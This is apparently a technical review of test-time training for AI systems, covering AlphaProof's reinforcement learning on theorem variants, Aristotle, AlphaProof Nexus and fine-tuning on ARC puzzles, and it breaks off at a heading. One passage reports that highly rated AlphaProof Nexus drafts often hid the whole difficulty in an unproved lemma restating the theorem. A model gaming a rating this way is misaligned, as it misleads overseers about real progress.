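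3. A separate program makes small mechanical changes, for example by altering a hypothesis or the conclusion.
4. Lean checks that each variant is a well-formed statement. It does not check whether the variant is true.
5. The system picks out promising variants, for instance those whose text is very similar to the target, and asks the model for variants of those. It repeats this up to 15 times and then removes duplicates.

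The process produces hundreds of thousands of variants for each target, some of which will be false. For example, a variant might claim that α = 0 is the only solution to Problem 1, and AlphaProof could disprove this by checking that α = 2 also works. The disproof also becomes training data.

Textual similarity to the target is only a rough guide to whether a variant will help. A variant that differs from the target by one symbol can be trivial or just as hard as the target, and the lemma about adding 2 might not look much like Problem 1. Hubert and colleagues report that both the quality and the number of variants affect how well test-time RL works.

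### Practice on the variants

Test-time RL starts from a copy of the general prover. The target and its variants go into one pool, and a program called the matchmaker chooses which statement to try next and how many search simulations to run on it. It prioritizes statements that AlphaProof has rarely tried and those it proves on some attempts but not others. In main training, the matchmaker gives these ten times the weight of statements that AlphaProof has repeatedly failed to prove, and a thousand times the weight of those it proves reliably. The matchmaker drops any statement that AlphaProof has disproved.

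The supplement to the *Nature* paper gives the settings for both kinds of training.

| Setting | Main training | Test-time RL |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts before an unsolved statement loses priority | 8 | 5 |
| Simulations on the first attempt | 250 | 125 |
| Increase in simulations for each recent failure | ×1.17 | ×2 |
| Share of training examples from a fixed older collection | 10% | 25% |
| Position–tactic pairs kept from new proofs | 60 million | 20 million |
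| Training steps | 1 million | 2.5 million |

Test-time RL starts with a quick attempt at each statement, then steeply increases the number of simulations. After three failed attempts, a variant gets 1,000 simulations, compared with about 400 in main training.

If AlphaProof then proves the variant in eight steps, it gains eight training examples, one for each tactic that worked. This is expert iteration on a collection of closely related theorems. AlphaProof discards failed attempts, so its early examples come from the easier variants. The fixed collection contains human-written proofs and examples from the general prover, and its larger share presumably helps the copy keep its general skills.

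The target is in the pool from the beginning, so AlphaProof doesn't need to master the variants before it tries the target. Once it proves the target, the matchmaker stops assigning both the target and its variants. If it doesn't prove the target, the run continues until the compute budget runs out. Lean checks any finished proof again in a separate run, and a further check confirms that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms.

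Test-time RL does much more than change the order in which a search tries things. The table lists 2.5 times as many training steps for it as for the main training that produced the general prover. The learning algorithm and reward are almost identical in both cases. The main difference is the collection of statements, which another program builds around the target theorem.

### How much test-time RL helped

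Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on formal-imo, a set of 258 past non-geometry IMO problems, and on 189 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates. The table shows the percentage of problems solved. Budgets are averages per problem and exclude main training.

| Problems | Search, 2 TPU-minutes | Search, 12 TPU-hours | Test-time RL, 50 TPU-days | Test-time RL, 500 TPU-days |
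|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Formal-imo, all** | 33.2 | 43.7 | 53.9 | 58.3 |
| Algebra | 44.8 | 53.1 | 67.9 | 72.6 |
| Number theory | 38.6 | 61.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 |
| Combinatorics | 11.2 | 13.5 | 17.6 | 20.3 |
| **Putnam, all** | 27.9 | 39.4 | 45.5 | 56.1 |
| Algebra | 26.9 | 41.2 | 48.7 | 61.5 |
| Analysis | 40.1 | 43.0 | 51.8 | 64.3 |
| Number theory | 27.2 | 39.5 | 57.6 | 66.7 |
| Linear algebra | 16.5 | 16.7 | 27.8 | 38.9 |
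| Geometry | 4.3 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 35.0 |

The Putnam geometry figure for 12 TPU-hours looks suspect. It is identical to the number theory figure for the same budget, and it would mean that 12 TPU-hours of search beat 500 TPU-days of learning. With only 20 geometry problems, the figure would be weak evidence even if correct.

Results on formal-imo improved least in combinatorics, possibly because of the training data. On a sample of 50 IMO problems, the translation system produced a correct Lean statement on its first try for 81% of the algebra problems and 77% of the number theory problems, but only 33% of the combinatorics problems. AlphaProof may therefore have had far fewer good combinatorics problems to practice on, both before and during test-time RL.

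Search solved 97.7% of the test problems on the easier miniF2F benchmark with 12 TPU-hours, which left little room for test-time RL to improve. Test-time RL solved 97.5% with 50 TPU-days and 99.6% with 500.

The main problem with these results is that test-time RL had far more compute than search. Fifty TPU-days is 100 times as much as 12 TPU-hours, and 500 TPU-days is 1,000 times as much. Hubert and colleagues plot the two methods on separate axes, search in hours and test-time RL in days, and do not compare them at the same budget.

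Increasing the search budget from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours, a factor of 360, raised the formal-imo score by 10.5 points, or about 4.1 points for each tenfold increase. By rough extrapolation, search would reach about 52% with 50 TPU-days and 56% with 500. Test-time RL reached 53.9% and 58.3% with those budgets. On the Putnam problems, the same calculation predicts 48% and 53% for search, while test-time RL reached 45.5% and 56.1%.

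This estimate favours search, because it assumes that returns never diminish and extrapolates a thousandfold from two measurements. But it means that most of the gain in the overall scores could have come from compute. The comparison also varies by subject. In formal-imo algebra, the extrapolated search score at 500 TPU-days is 63%, well below the 72.6% that test-time RL achieved. In number theory, it is 88%, well above test-time RL's 75.7%, though search would probably have levelled off long before reaching 88%.

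There is some other evidence that learning matters. According to Rute, Kohli said in the podcast that earlier approaches could not solve the 2024 IMO problems even with months of computing, but this is a second-hand remark without details of the comparison. The experiments with Evariste are better evidence, since a frozen model levelled off while a learning model with a similar number of attempts continued to improve. However, those experiments involved a different system and learning across a whole collection of theorems.

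### One pool for many theorems

For the benchmark results, Hubert and colleagues ran test-time RL on many target theorems at once, with all their variants in a shared pool. The network that proved one IMO problem had therefore also practised on variants of others. Some of the improvement may come from this wider practice, much as Evariste improved on the validation problems it had trained on.

The scale of the run makes this a serious possibility. An average of 500 TPU-days on each of 258 problems comes to 129,000 TPU-days, more than all of AlphaProof's main reinforcement learning. A useful control would have been to give the general prover another 129,000 TPU-days of ordinary training and then test it with search alone. Without that control, it's hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the variants and how much from longer training.

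If AlphaProof trained on only one theorem, its chance of proving it might be lower than the averages suggest, because the network would not learn from other targets, or higher, because all of the practice would concern that theorem. The compute used on each theorem also differs from the average. The matchmaker stops working on a theorem once AlphaProof has proved it, so the remaining theorems get more than an equal share. Raising the average on formal-imo from 50 to 500 TPU-days per problem solved about 11 more problems, which took over 10,000 additional TPU-days for each one.

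*ProofOptimizer* (2025) also uses joint training at test time. It describes a model that shortens existing Lean proofs, one version of which trains by reinforcement learning on both of the paper's evaluation sets together. A valid proof that is 40% shorter than the original earns a reward of 0.4, so the model gets a graded score even though Lean only accepts or rejects proofs. The original proof stays in the prompt throughout, so any improvement during training must come from changes to the weights.

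### The 2024 Olympiad

The IMO results come closer to a test on individual new problems. The team stopped main training and fixed all settings before the organisers released the 2024 problems. Experts then translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand, but failed to formalise Problem 5 on the first day. In a side experiment, the automatic translator succeeded on Problems 1, 2 and 6.

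Four of the five problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, so AlphaProof needed a specific statement to prove. Another Gemini model, which could run Python code, generated 500 candidate answers for each problem. AlphaProof then tried to refute each candidate, using up to ten minutes of tree search. It eliminated 99% of the wrong answers to Problem 1 and 98% of those to Problem 2, but only 7% of those to Problem 6.

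Test-time RL then found proofs for Problems 1, 2 and 6, taking two to three days for each. Only five human contestants solved Problem 6. AlphaProof proved neither of the combinatorics problems, and a separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers gave every solution full marks. The combined score was 28 out of 42, one point short of a gold medal.

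Two to three days is elapsed time, which is a poor measure of compute because 50 chips running for one day use 50 TPU-days. Human contestants have nine hours for all six problems. The result shows that the method can work on problems that nobody could have included in the main training, but not how well a frozen AlphaProof would have done with the same chips and time.

The *Nature* paper has a minor inconsistency, in that one figure marks Problem 2 as unsolved while another prints AlphaProof's proof of it. Wieser (2025), in *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, invited questions about the paper on a forum for Lean users. A reader asked about the inconsistency there in February 2026 and had received no reply by the end of that month. The first figure may show a later benchmark run that failed on a problem the competition version had proved.

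### Practice on lemmas and on easier integrals

A year later, Harmonic's system *Aristotle* (The Harmonic Team, 2025) solved five of the six problems at the 2025 IMO, with machine-verified solutions. A separate solver handles plane geometry outside Lean. For everything else, Aristotle uses a language model to guide a tree search, as AlphaProof does, but it gets its practice problems from attempts to plan a proof.

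The model writes an informal proof of the target theorem, then rewrites it as a series of lemmas with short proofs. It translates the lemmas into Lean and corrects any errors that Lean reports. The search tries to prove the lemmas and then the theorem. If the theorem remains unproved, the model keeps the proved lemmas, adds new ones and tries again.

Aristotle uses test-time training within this loop. It attempts the theorem and its lemmas, and if the theorem is still unproved, it retrains on material from those searches before the next round. A proved lemma provides training data and can also appear in the final proof, whereas AlphaProof's variants provide only training data. For example, AlphaProof's network can learn a useful tactic from a proof of Problem 1 for integers, but AlphaProof does not supply that result as a usable fact when it searches for a proof of the full theorem.

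Harmonic found that retraining let Aristotle solve difficult problems that the original model had failed on with the same search budget. This comparison is better than AlphaProof's in one respect, because it holds the search budget constant, but that budget excludes the earlier attempts and the retraining. The account of the method also omits how many problems were involved. Harmonic found retraining useful, too, when a problem involves definitions that have few ready-made theorems in Lean. The model has to combine many basic commands to prove anything about these definitions, and it can learn combinations that worked in its first attempts.

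AlphaProof and Aristotle both depend on Lean, but practice on variants can work with other checkers. Hubert and colleagues compare their method with LADDER (Simonds and Yoshiyama, 2025), in which a language model repeatedly simplifies an integral and learns from the simpler versions. For example, the model could simplify ∫x²eˣdx to ∫xeˣdx and then to ∫eˣdx, with other simplifications branching off to form a tree.

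LADDER checks answers numerically. Suppose the model proposes (x−1)eˣ as the integral of xeˣ. Between 0 and 1 this formula gives 0 − (−1) = 1, and a program that adds up the area under the curve also gets 1. Agreement over several intervals is strong evidence that the answer is right, though it isn't a proof. The check needs no solved examples, so every simplified integral can serve as practice.

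### AlphaProof Nexus and the move back to frozen models

AlphaProof and Aristotle first succeeded on competition problems, which people design to be solvable with known methods. Hubert and colleagues left open whether practice on variants would work as well in research mathematics. Google DeepMind did not test this with its next system in this line.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, which uses a general language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to write and revise Lean proofs. The model can call AlphaProof to fill in missing steps, but AlphaProof runs only as a short tree search, typically with 400 simulations. The team left test-time RL off because it preferred to use the compute for the language model.

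The system learns from its attempts by changing text, while the weights of both its models stay the same. On problem 125 from the mathematician Paul Erdős, the model drafted a proof with several gaps and sent them to AlphaProof, which filled all but one. The model assessed this gap as too large for a single step and split it into smaller lemmas, and AlphaProof then proved everything that remained. Each finished draft goes into a shared database with comments on what worked, and later attempts start from these drafts.

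A proof checker gives an evolutionary search little guidance, because every incomplete proof fails in the same way. AlphaProof Nexus therefore has a cheaper Gemini model compare up to seven drafts at a time and rank them by how promising they look. The system converts these rankings into chess-style ratings and mostly builds on drafts with high ratings. However, a draft can receive a high rating without any real progress on the proof. Among failed attempts with high ratings, Tsoukalas and colleagues often found that the model had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma, which restated the theorem in slightly different words.

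AlphaProof Nexus solved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems the team gave it, for a few hundred dollars each. Two of the nine had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

The team then tried simpler systems on the same nine Erdős problems. A basic agent with only Gemini 3.1 Pro and feedback from Lean solved all nine. AlphaProof's tree search alone solved none, and the basic agent also solved none when it used smaller Gemini models. The team published detailed cost comparisons for six of the problems. The full system was two to five times cheaper than the basic agent on two of them, including problem 125, and about half as cost-efficient on the other four.

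These nine problems are a biased sample because the team chose them after the full system had solved them. Testing on them can show which parts of the system were unnecessary for its successes, but not whether the basic agent would have solved problems that the full system missed. The results also provide no direct evidence about test-time RL, since none of the systems used it.

The cost of test-time RL makes the decision easier to understand. Tsoukalas and colleagues estimate that AlphaProof's share of the work took about 27.5 TPU-hours per problem, or $60. At that rate, 50 TPU-days of test-time RL would cost about $2,600, and 500 TPU-days about $26,000. The team could run AlphaProof Nexus on a problem many times for the same money. The basic agent's results also suggest that a strong enough language model can already provide much of the guidance that AlphaProof had to learn.

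Other recent work on Erdős problems also relies heavily on general language models. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle produced a Lean proof in January 2026 after a user ran it on a response from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro. The write-up describes this as the first recognised case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution in the literature. Aristotle can retrain on its own attempts, but it also uses search and lemmas, so the proof does not show whether retraining contributed.

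In October 2026, *h1* compared another prover with AlphaProof Nexus on the six Erdős problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues had used for their cost comparison. The other prover solved five. On problem 125, where the full AlphaProof Nexus had the clearest advantage over the basic agent, every attempt hit Lean's time limits.

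## Fine-tuning a model on each ARC puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a collection of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same hidden rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver must then work out the output for a new input. Unlike AlphaProof's target theorems, an ARC puzzle comes with solved examples, so a model can train on the puzzle by learning to imitate them, which is test-time fine-tuning.

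The grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. A typical puzzle has three of these example pairs, called demonstrations (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*). The solver gets two attempts at each test input, and an attempt counts only if every cell is right. Every puzzle has a different rule, and none requires language or factual knowledge. Two people who tried the 100 private test puzzles scored 97% and 98%, while GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles.

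Suppose the rule is that coloured cells fall down the grid until they hit the bottom or another coloured cell. Most people would see this at once if a red cell dropped from the top row to the bottom row in one demonstration, and a blue cell and a green cell dropped in different columns in another.

### Making a training set from one puzzle

Three demonstrations are very little to train on, so the system first turns them into more exercises. If the demonstrations are A, B and C, it can treat C as the test and show the model only A and B. The system already has the output for C, so it can train the model to produce that output. This leave-one-out construction gives three exercises, because A and B can each be held out in the same way.

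The system then transforms each exercise by applying the same symmetry to every grid in it. A square grid has eight symmetries, made up of four rotations (including no rotation), each with or without a reflection. After a quarter turn clockwise, the cells in the example above move left instead of down. This changes the rule, but the exercise is still a consistent puzzle with a known answer.

Swapping colours also produces new puzzles. If only red cells fall and blue ones stay put, swapping red and blue throughout gives a puzzle in which only blue cells fall. There are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to permute ten colours, and a system samples a few of them. With ten colourings, the puzzle yields 3 × 8 × 10 = 240 exercises. Changing the order of the two remaining demonstrations would double this to 480.

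All 240 exercises still come from three demonstrations. If no demonstration has two coloured cells in one column, the rule could also be that every coloured cell moves to the bottom row. Both rules fit every exercise, no matter how many rotations and colourings the system adds, so which rule the model applies depends on its earlier training.

The transformations also contain knowledge that people supplied. They work because ARC's rules usually still make sense when the grids are turned sideways or recoloured, which would not be true of a page of handwriting.

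### Training, prediction and the vote

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) used Llama language models with 1 to 8 billion weights, which read each grid as rows of digits. They first fine-tuned the models on similar synthetic puzzles. For each test puzzle, they then trained a separate LoRA add-on of rank 128 with two passes over at most 250 exercises.

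If an exercise holds out the pair (x, y), the basic loss is

−log p(y | the other demonstrations, x; θ),

where p is the probability that the model with weights θ gives to the correct output grid. Training lowers this loss by changing only the add-on. Akyürek and colleagues also added the loss on the outputs of the other demonstrations, except the first, because nothing could reveal the rule before the model has seen one complete pair.

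The model has to be very accurate on each cell to get a whole grid right. If it gives the correct colour a probability of 99% in each cell, a grid of 100 cells is entirely right with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9% per cell, the probability is about 90%. Training on one puzzle can therefore help even when the model has already found the rule, by making it apply the rule more reliably.

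After training, the system transforms the real test puzzle in several ways, asks the model for an answer to each version, and reverses the transformation on each answer. If t is a transformation, the prediction is

ŷ = t⁻¹(model(t(puzzle))).

Akyürek and colleagues used rotations and flips, with two orderings of the demonstrations for each, and chose the final answers in two rounds of voting. The first round kept up to three answers for each transformation, and the second picked the two most common answers among those.

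The vote is needed because the system can check whether its model reproduces the demonstrations, but not whether the output for the new input is right. Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't Throw the Baby Out with the Bathwater*, argue that voting works because there are many possible wrong answers and only one right one, so wrong answers tend to scatter while right ones agree. Voting fails if the model has settled on the wrong rule, since the wrong answers then agree too.

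Finally, the system discards the add-on and starts the next puzzle from the same base model.

### Which parts of the method matter

Akyürek and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time, using the model with 1 billion weights on 80 puzzles of varied difficulty. (They print some of the results as percentages, but the losses they report fit only counts of puzzles.)

| Version | Puzzles solved out of 80 |
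|---|---|
| Full method | 29 |
| No loss on the other demonstrations | 26 |
| One add-on shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Each pair as a separate exercise, with no other demonstrations shown | 18 |
| No rotations, flips or other transformations | 13 |
| No test-time fine-tuning | 5 |

The transformations mattered most. The leave-one-out format also helped a lot, perhaps because, like the test, it requires the model to read some demonstrations and apply their rule to a new input. Akyürek and colleagues tuned the training settings on these same 80 puzzles, so the full method's score is probably somewhat inflated.

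The shared add-on's result is especially relevant to whether each objective needs its own heuristics. One add-on trained on every puzzle did worse than separate add-ons for each puzzle, even though it had more data. The opposite happened on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 reasoning tasks written mostly in ordinary language. Test-time fine-tuning on ten examples per task raised the average score from 50.5% to 57.8%, and sharing one add-on across tasks raised it further. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that the written instructions make those tasks easy to tell apart and that training on many of them helps with others, whereas ARC puzzles all have the same format and may require conflicting changes to the weights.

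On all 400 public evaluation puzzles, their 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 18.3% to 47.1%. This gain came from the weight updates, the transformed predictions and the vote together. With a stronger base model from another team, BARC, the method reached 53.0%. Adding BARC's program-writing system raised the score to about 62%, slightly above the average person's 60.2%.

The same combination scored only 47.5% on 100 semi-private puzzles, which ARC's organisers had not published. Akyürek and colleagues suggest these puzzles may differ more from the training data, and acknowledge that Llama may have seen the public puzzles during its original training. The gap between the scores on the two sets was about fifteen points, and the organisers treat a gap of more than ten as a sign of overfitting.

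### How much the weight updates add

Cole and Osman, who competed as MindsAI, introduced test-time fine-tuning to ARC in 2023. They update all of the model's weights instead of using LoRA. Their model, LongT5, is an older type of language model that can process the whole puzzle at once instead of strictly left to right.

They measured the steps separately on ARC's private puzzles, with a limit of two hours for the whole run on one older graphics card, or a little over a minute per puzzle. The frozen model scored 5%. Transforming the puzzle and voting raised this to 13%, and fine-tuning before the same voting step tripled that to 39%. However, the frozen model did not get to use the training time for more attempts.

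The gain from fine-tuning also depended on earlier training. A larger model that had seen about a tenth of the ARC training data scored 10% when frozen, compared with 5% for the main model. After fine-tuning and voting, the larger model scored 26% and the main model 39%. Cole and Osman conclude that a model needs extensive practice on ARC-like puzzles before it can learn efficiently from a single new one.

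In *Product of Experts with LLMs*, Franzen, Disselhoff and Hartmann (2025) added the steps in a different order. Their team, the ARChitects, used LoRA at rank 32 and made 64 updates per puzzle. This took an average of 12 seconds with a 3-billion-weight Llama model and 51 seconds with an 8-billion-weight NeMo model, both on one RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. The table shows the percentage of the 400 public evaluation puzzles they solved after adding each step.

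| Steps included | Llama, 3 billion | NeMo, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model, two sampled answers | 14.9 | 18.3 |
| + test-time fine-tuning | 40.9 | 44.5 |
| + answers from 16 transformed versions | 52.9 | 62.5 |
| + scoring each answer under 16 versions | 59.5 | 67.6 |
| + systematic search for likely answers | 61.4 | 71.6 |

Fine-tuning gave the largest single gain, about 26 points for each model. The remaining steps, which don't change the weights, together added 27 points for the larger model.

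In the last step, the system builds an answer cell by cell and abandons any partial grid whose probability falls below 9%. At most 11 complete grids can pass this threshold for one version of the puzzle, because their probabilities cannot add up to more than 100%. Abandoning unlikely grids keeps the search small when the model assigns most of the probability to a few grids.

The scoring step multiplies an answer's probabilities across the transformed versions of the puzzle, so an answer that looks very unlikely in even one version drops down the ranking. For example, if answer P gets probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.01 in three versions and answer Q gets 0.3 in all of them, P has the higher average, but Q has the higher product (0.027 compared with 0.0049). Choosing by product solved 71.6% of the puzzles, compared with 66.6% when choosing by average.

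The lack of a checker limited how much additional search could help. With the 9% threshold, the correct answer was among the candidates for 76.0% of puzzles. Lowering the threshold to 0.5% raised this to 83.5%, but the score rose only from 71.6% to 71.8%, because the system also had about nine times as many candidates to choose from. The total running time rose from 21 to 135 hours.

Franzen and colleagues also tried their method on Sudoku. They fine-tuned the model once on 128,000 puzzles and did not train it further on each new puzzle, because the rules never change. It solved 53% of new puzzles. Whenever the correct solution was among the candidates, the system picked it, since a Sudoku solution is easy to verify.

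### The 2024 competition

These systems competed for the ARC Prize in 2024, when the best score on the private puzzles rose from 33% to 55.5%. MindsAI had the highest score but did not publish its code, so the first prize went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. Cole and Osman report 58% for their final version.

In their report on the competition, Chollet and colleagues distinguish two approaches. Transduction predicts the output grid directly, as all the fine-tuned models above do. Induction looks for a program that turns each demonstration's input into its output, then runs the program on the test input. Every leading transductive system that used a language model relied on test-time training, and no transductive system with frozen weights scored above 11%.

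Frozen models could do much better by induction, because the programs they write can be partly checked against the demonstrations. Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of Python programs per puzzle, discarded those that failed on the demonstrations, and scored 43% on the semi-private puzzles. Jeremy Berman used evolutionary search with a frozen commercial model and scored 53.6% on the semi-private puzzles. This was almost the same as the ARChitects' score on the private set, but the rules for his leaderboard allowed about 1,000 times as much compute.

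Models that predict grids directly and systems that write programs tended to solve different puzzles, but test-time fine-tuning narrowed this difference. Akyürek and colleagues report that BARC's transductive model, which predicts grids directly, originally solved 42.2% of the puzzles that BARC's program-writing system solved, and 73.5% with their fine-tuning method. Chollet and colleagues say that the best systems of either kind scored only about 40% alone, and that the top scores all came from combining the two. They count the ARChitects among these combinations, although the system Franzen and colleagues describe predicts grids directly and writes no programs.

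The report also gives a reason to interpret these scores cautiously. In the 2020 competition, the best entry solved 20% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through simple programs, but 49% of the puzzles were solved by at least one entry, and all the entries used some form of brute force. Together, programs that learned nothing could therefore solve about half of the test set. Chollet and colleagues nevertheless expected test-time training to become the main way language-model systems handle unfamiliar tasks, and predicted that it would become popular from 2026.

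### Training from nothing on a single puzzle

The fine-tuned systems all start from a model that has already learned from a great deal of data. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC (2025) starts with random weights and trains on one puzzle only. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, report that its network has just 76,000 weights, takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on an ordinary graphics card, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. (ARC-AGI-1 is the current name for the original set.)

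CompressARC looks for the shortest description of the puzzle. Storing a 10 × 10 grid with ten possible colours cell by cell takes 100 × log₂10, or about 332 bits. If the grid is entirely blue, the description "all blue" takes far fewer bits. A rule that explains several grids saves even more, because the description states it only once. CompressARC assumes that the shortest description of the demonstrations will usually contain the right rule, and so also give the right output for the test input.

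Trying every possible description would take far too long, so CompressARC trains a network to approximate the shortest one. The network turns a compact code z into the puzzle's grids, and the loss has roughly the form

−log p(grids | z, θ) + information in z + penalty on θ.

The first term is large when the network reproduces the known grids badly. The other two penalise memorising the grids in the code or in the weights. The system reduces the total by gradient descent, the usual method of making many small changes to the weights, and does not try alternative answers.

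CompressARC's architecture still contains some prior knowledge, because people designed it around the symmetries of grids, but it trains only on the puzzle it is solving. Its score of 20% is well below those of the fine-tuned language models, and it solved only 4% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2, a harder set that the organisers released in 2025.

### Trading earlier training against practice on the puzzle

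*Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) measures how far training on a puzzle at test time can replace pretraining. It uses two small models designed for ARC. VARC has 18 million weights and treats a puzzle as an image, while TRM has 7 million and revises its answer repeatedly. Each model trains on one evaluation puzzle at a time and returns to its earlier weights after each one.

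They define a training budget as B = D × V × P, where D is the number of demonstrations, V is the number of transformed versions of the puzzle, and P is how many times the model sees each demonstration in each version. For a puzzle with three demonstrations, 51 versions and 100 presentations, B is 15,300. With 1,001 versions, it is 300,300.

They tested every combination of five amounts of pretraining (training on ARC's public training puzzles before the test) and four amounts of fine-tuning on each test puzzle. The table shows the percentage of the 400 evaluation puzzles solved for three of the five pretraining amounts. Both nonzero amounts shown use 51 versions of each training puzzle.

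| Model and pretraining | 51 versions, B = 15,300 | 51 versions, B = 300,300 | 1,001 versions, B = 15,300 | 1,001 versions, B = 300,300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **VARC**, none | 26.1 | 34.4 | 16.1 | 35.5 |
| VARC, 40 million presentations | 34.9 | 39.4 | 32.4 | 39.3 |
| VARC, 130 million presentations | 34.3 | 40.0 | 33.1 | 36.8 |
| **TRM**, none | 2.4 | 10.4 | 1.9 | 19.6 |
| TRM, 40 million presentations | 28.0 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 33.4 |
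| TRM, 130 million presentations | 29.0 | 33.4 | 31.4 | 37.5 |

More practice on the test puzzle helped in every comparison, with a median gain of about six points for VARC and five for TRM. More pretraining always helped TRM but improved VARC in only half of the comparisons. Using more versions of the test puzzle usually helped TRM and often hurt VARC. At a fixed budget, more versions mean fewer presentations of each. With 1,001 versions and a budget of 15,300 presentations, the model trains on each demonstration only about five times per version, which seems far too few for an untrained network.

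For VARC, practice could substitute for pretraining. It solved 34.4% of the puzzles with no pretraining and the large budget, and 34.9% with 40 million pretraining presentations and the small budget, a difference of two puzzles out of 400. Pretraining took 86.5 GPU-hours but is done only once, while the large budget took about 29 minutes per puzzle and the small one about 2. On these figures, pretraining saves compute only for someone attempting more than about 194 puzzles. Practice could not replace pretraining for TRM, whose best result without pretraining was far below its worst result with it.

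Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck ran each combination only once, so differences of a point or two could be chance. Both models scored higher in their original papers, at 54.5% for VARC and 44.6% for TRM. There, VARC had hundreds of thousands of extra generated examples, and TRM trained on the demonstrations of all the test puzzles together.

Joint training of that kind is cheap. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It trains on all the training and evaluation puzzles at once, with the test answers hidden, so, as with AlphaProof's shared pool, the score does not show what the system could do with one puzzle alone. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports a much higher score for a 75-million-weight model trained from scratch on ARC data, though the model solved only about 17%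 of ARC-AGI-2. Both sets of results are self-reported.

### Results since 2024

The 2024 methods scored in the low single digits on ARC-AGI-2 when it came out, according to *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025). Even so, NVARC won the 2025 competition using test-time training, with a score of 24.03%, followed by the ARChitects with 16.53% and MindsAI with 12.64%. NVARC built on the ARChitects' 2024 system and added a large amount of synthetic training data. Its entry cost about $0.20 per puzzle.

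SOAR, which won a paper prize, combines program search with weight updates. It fine-tunes a language model on records of the model's own program searches, much as expert iteration does in board games.

Models with frozen weights had outscored the competition entries by the end of 2025, but at a much higher cost. In their report on that year, Chollet and colleagues describe a program from the company Poetiq that has Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly check and revise its answers. The program raised the model's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%, and the cost per puzzle from $0.81 to $31.

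Search without learning also remains useful. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, at a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. They report that combining it with NVARC scored 31.53% on the 2026 competition's leaderboard, so the search evidently solved puzzles that the fine-tuned model missed.

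General-purpose commercial models have since solved most of ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 92.5% in July 2026, and OpenAI reported 95.0% for its GPT-6 Astra in September. Readers cannot tell from a score whether a company's model changed its weights during the test, but some of the methods behind recent results on ARC-AGI-3 are public. ARC-AGI-3 is a newer benchmark in which the system has to explore unfamiliar interactive environments.

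Those methods involve text. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% for the model in a standard setup that lets it carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 7.8% to 38.3% in OpenAI's own test when it could keep its earlier reasoning between steps and summarise old material instead of losing it. Neither setup updates the model's weights.

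## Reinforcement learning on a single open problem with a graded score

In many open problems in mathematics and engineering, unlike in ARC puzzles, a program can score any candidate solution, but there is nothing to imitate except the current record. A slightly better candidate gets a slightly better score, so a model can learn from its own attempts at the problem without needing variants of it.

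### AlphaEvolve and the frozen-model approach

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from 2025, showed how far frozen models can get on problems of this kind. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. People first write a starting program, a description of the problem with some advice, and an evaluator that turns any solution into a number. AlphaEvolve then samples earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt with their scores. Gemini models propose edits to one of the programs, the evaluator scores the result, and the new program goes into the database, which favours programs that score well or differ from the others.

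AlphaEvolve improved several mathematical records in this way. People provide some of its guidance through advice in the prompt, which can greatly affect the result.

The evaluator has to be exactly right, because the search optimises whatever the evaluator computes. Wang and colleagues note that AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for one inequality contains several typos, which turn the task into a different optimisation problem.

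### How TTT-Discover works

TTT-Discover keeps the database (its developers call it a buffer) and also trains the model. Each of its 50 rounds has five steps.

1. A selection rule picks eight earlier solutions from the buffer as starting points.
2. For each one, the model reads the problem description and the earlier solution, then writes 64 responses. A response contains some reasoning and a program.
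3. The checker scores all 512 programs. A program that fails the checks or runs out of time scores 0.
4. The two best results from each starting point go into the buffer, which holds about 1,000 solutions.
5. One update to the LoRA add-on makes the better responses more probable, and the next round uses the updated model.

The system returns the best of its 25,600 attempts. A run with gpt-oss-120b costs about $500, or around two cents per attempt. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used almost the same settings for every problem.

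In the kernel and contest tasks, the program is the solution, but in the mathematical tasks it has to produce the solution, usually by running its own numerical search for several minutes. In those tasks, the model therefore learns to write good search programs for one particular problem.

A model that begins the first round with the record solution may only make small changes to it, so Yuksekgonul and colleagues started the mathematical problems from random functions. For one programming contest, they started from another AI system's program, which would have come fifth.

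### One great answer or a good average

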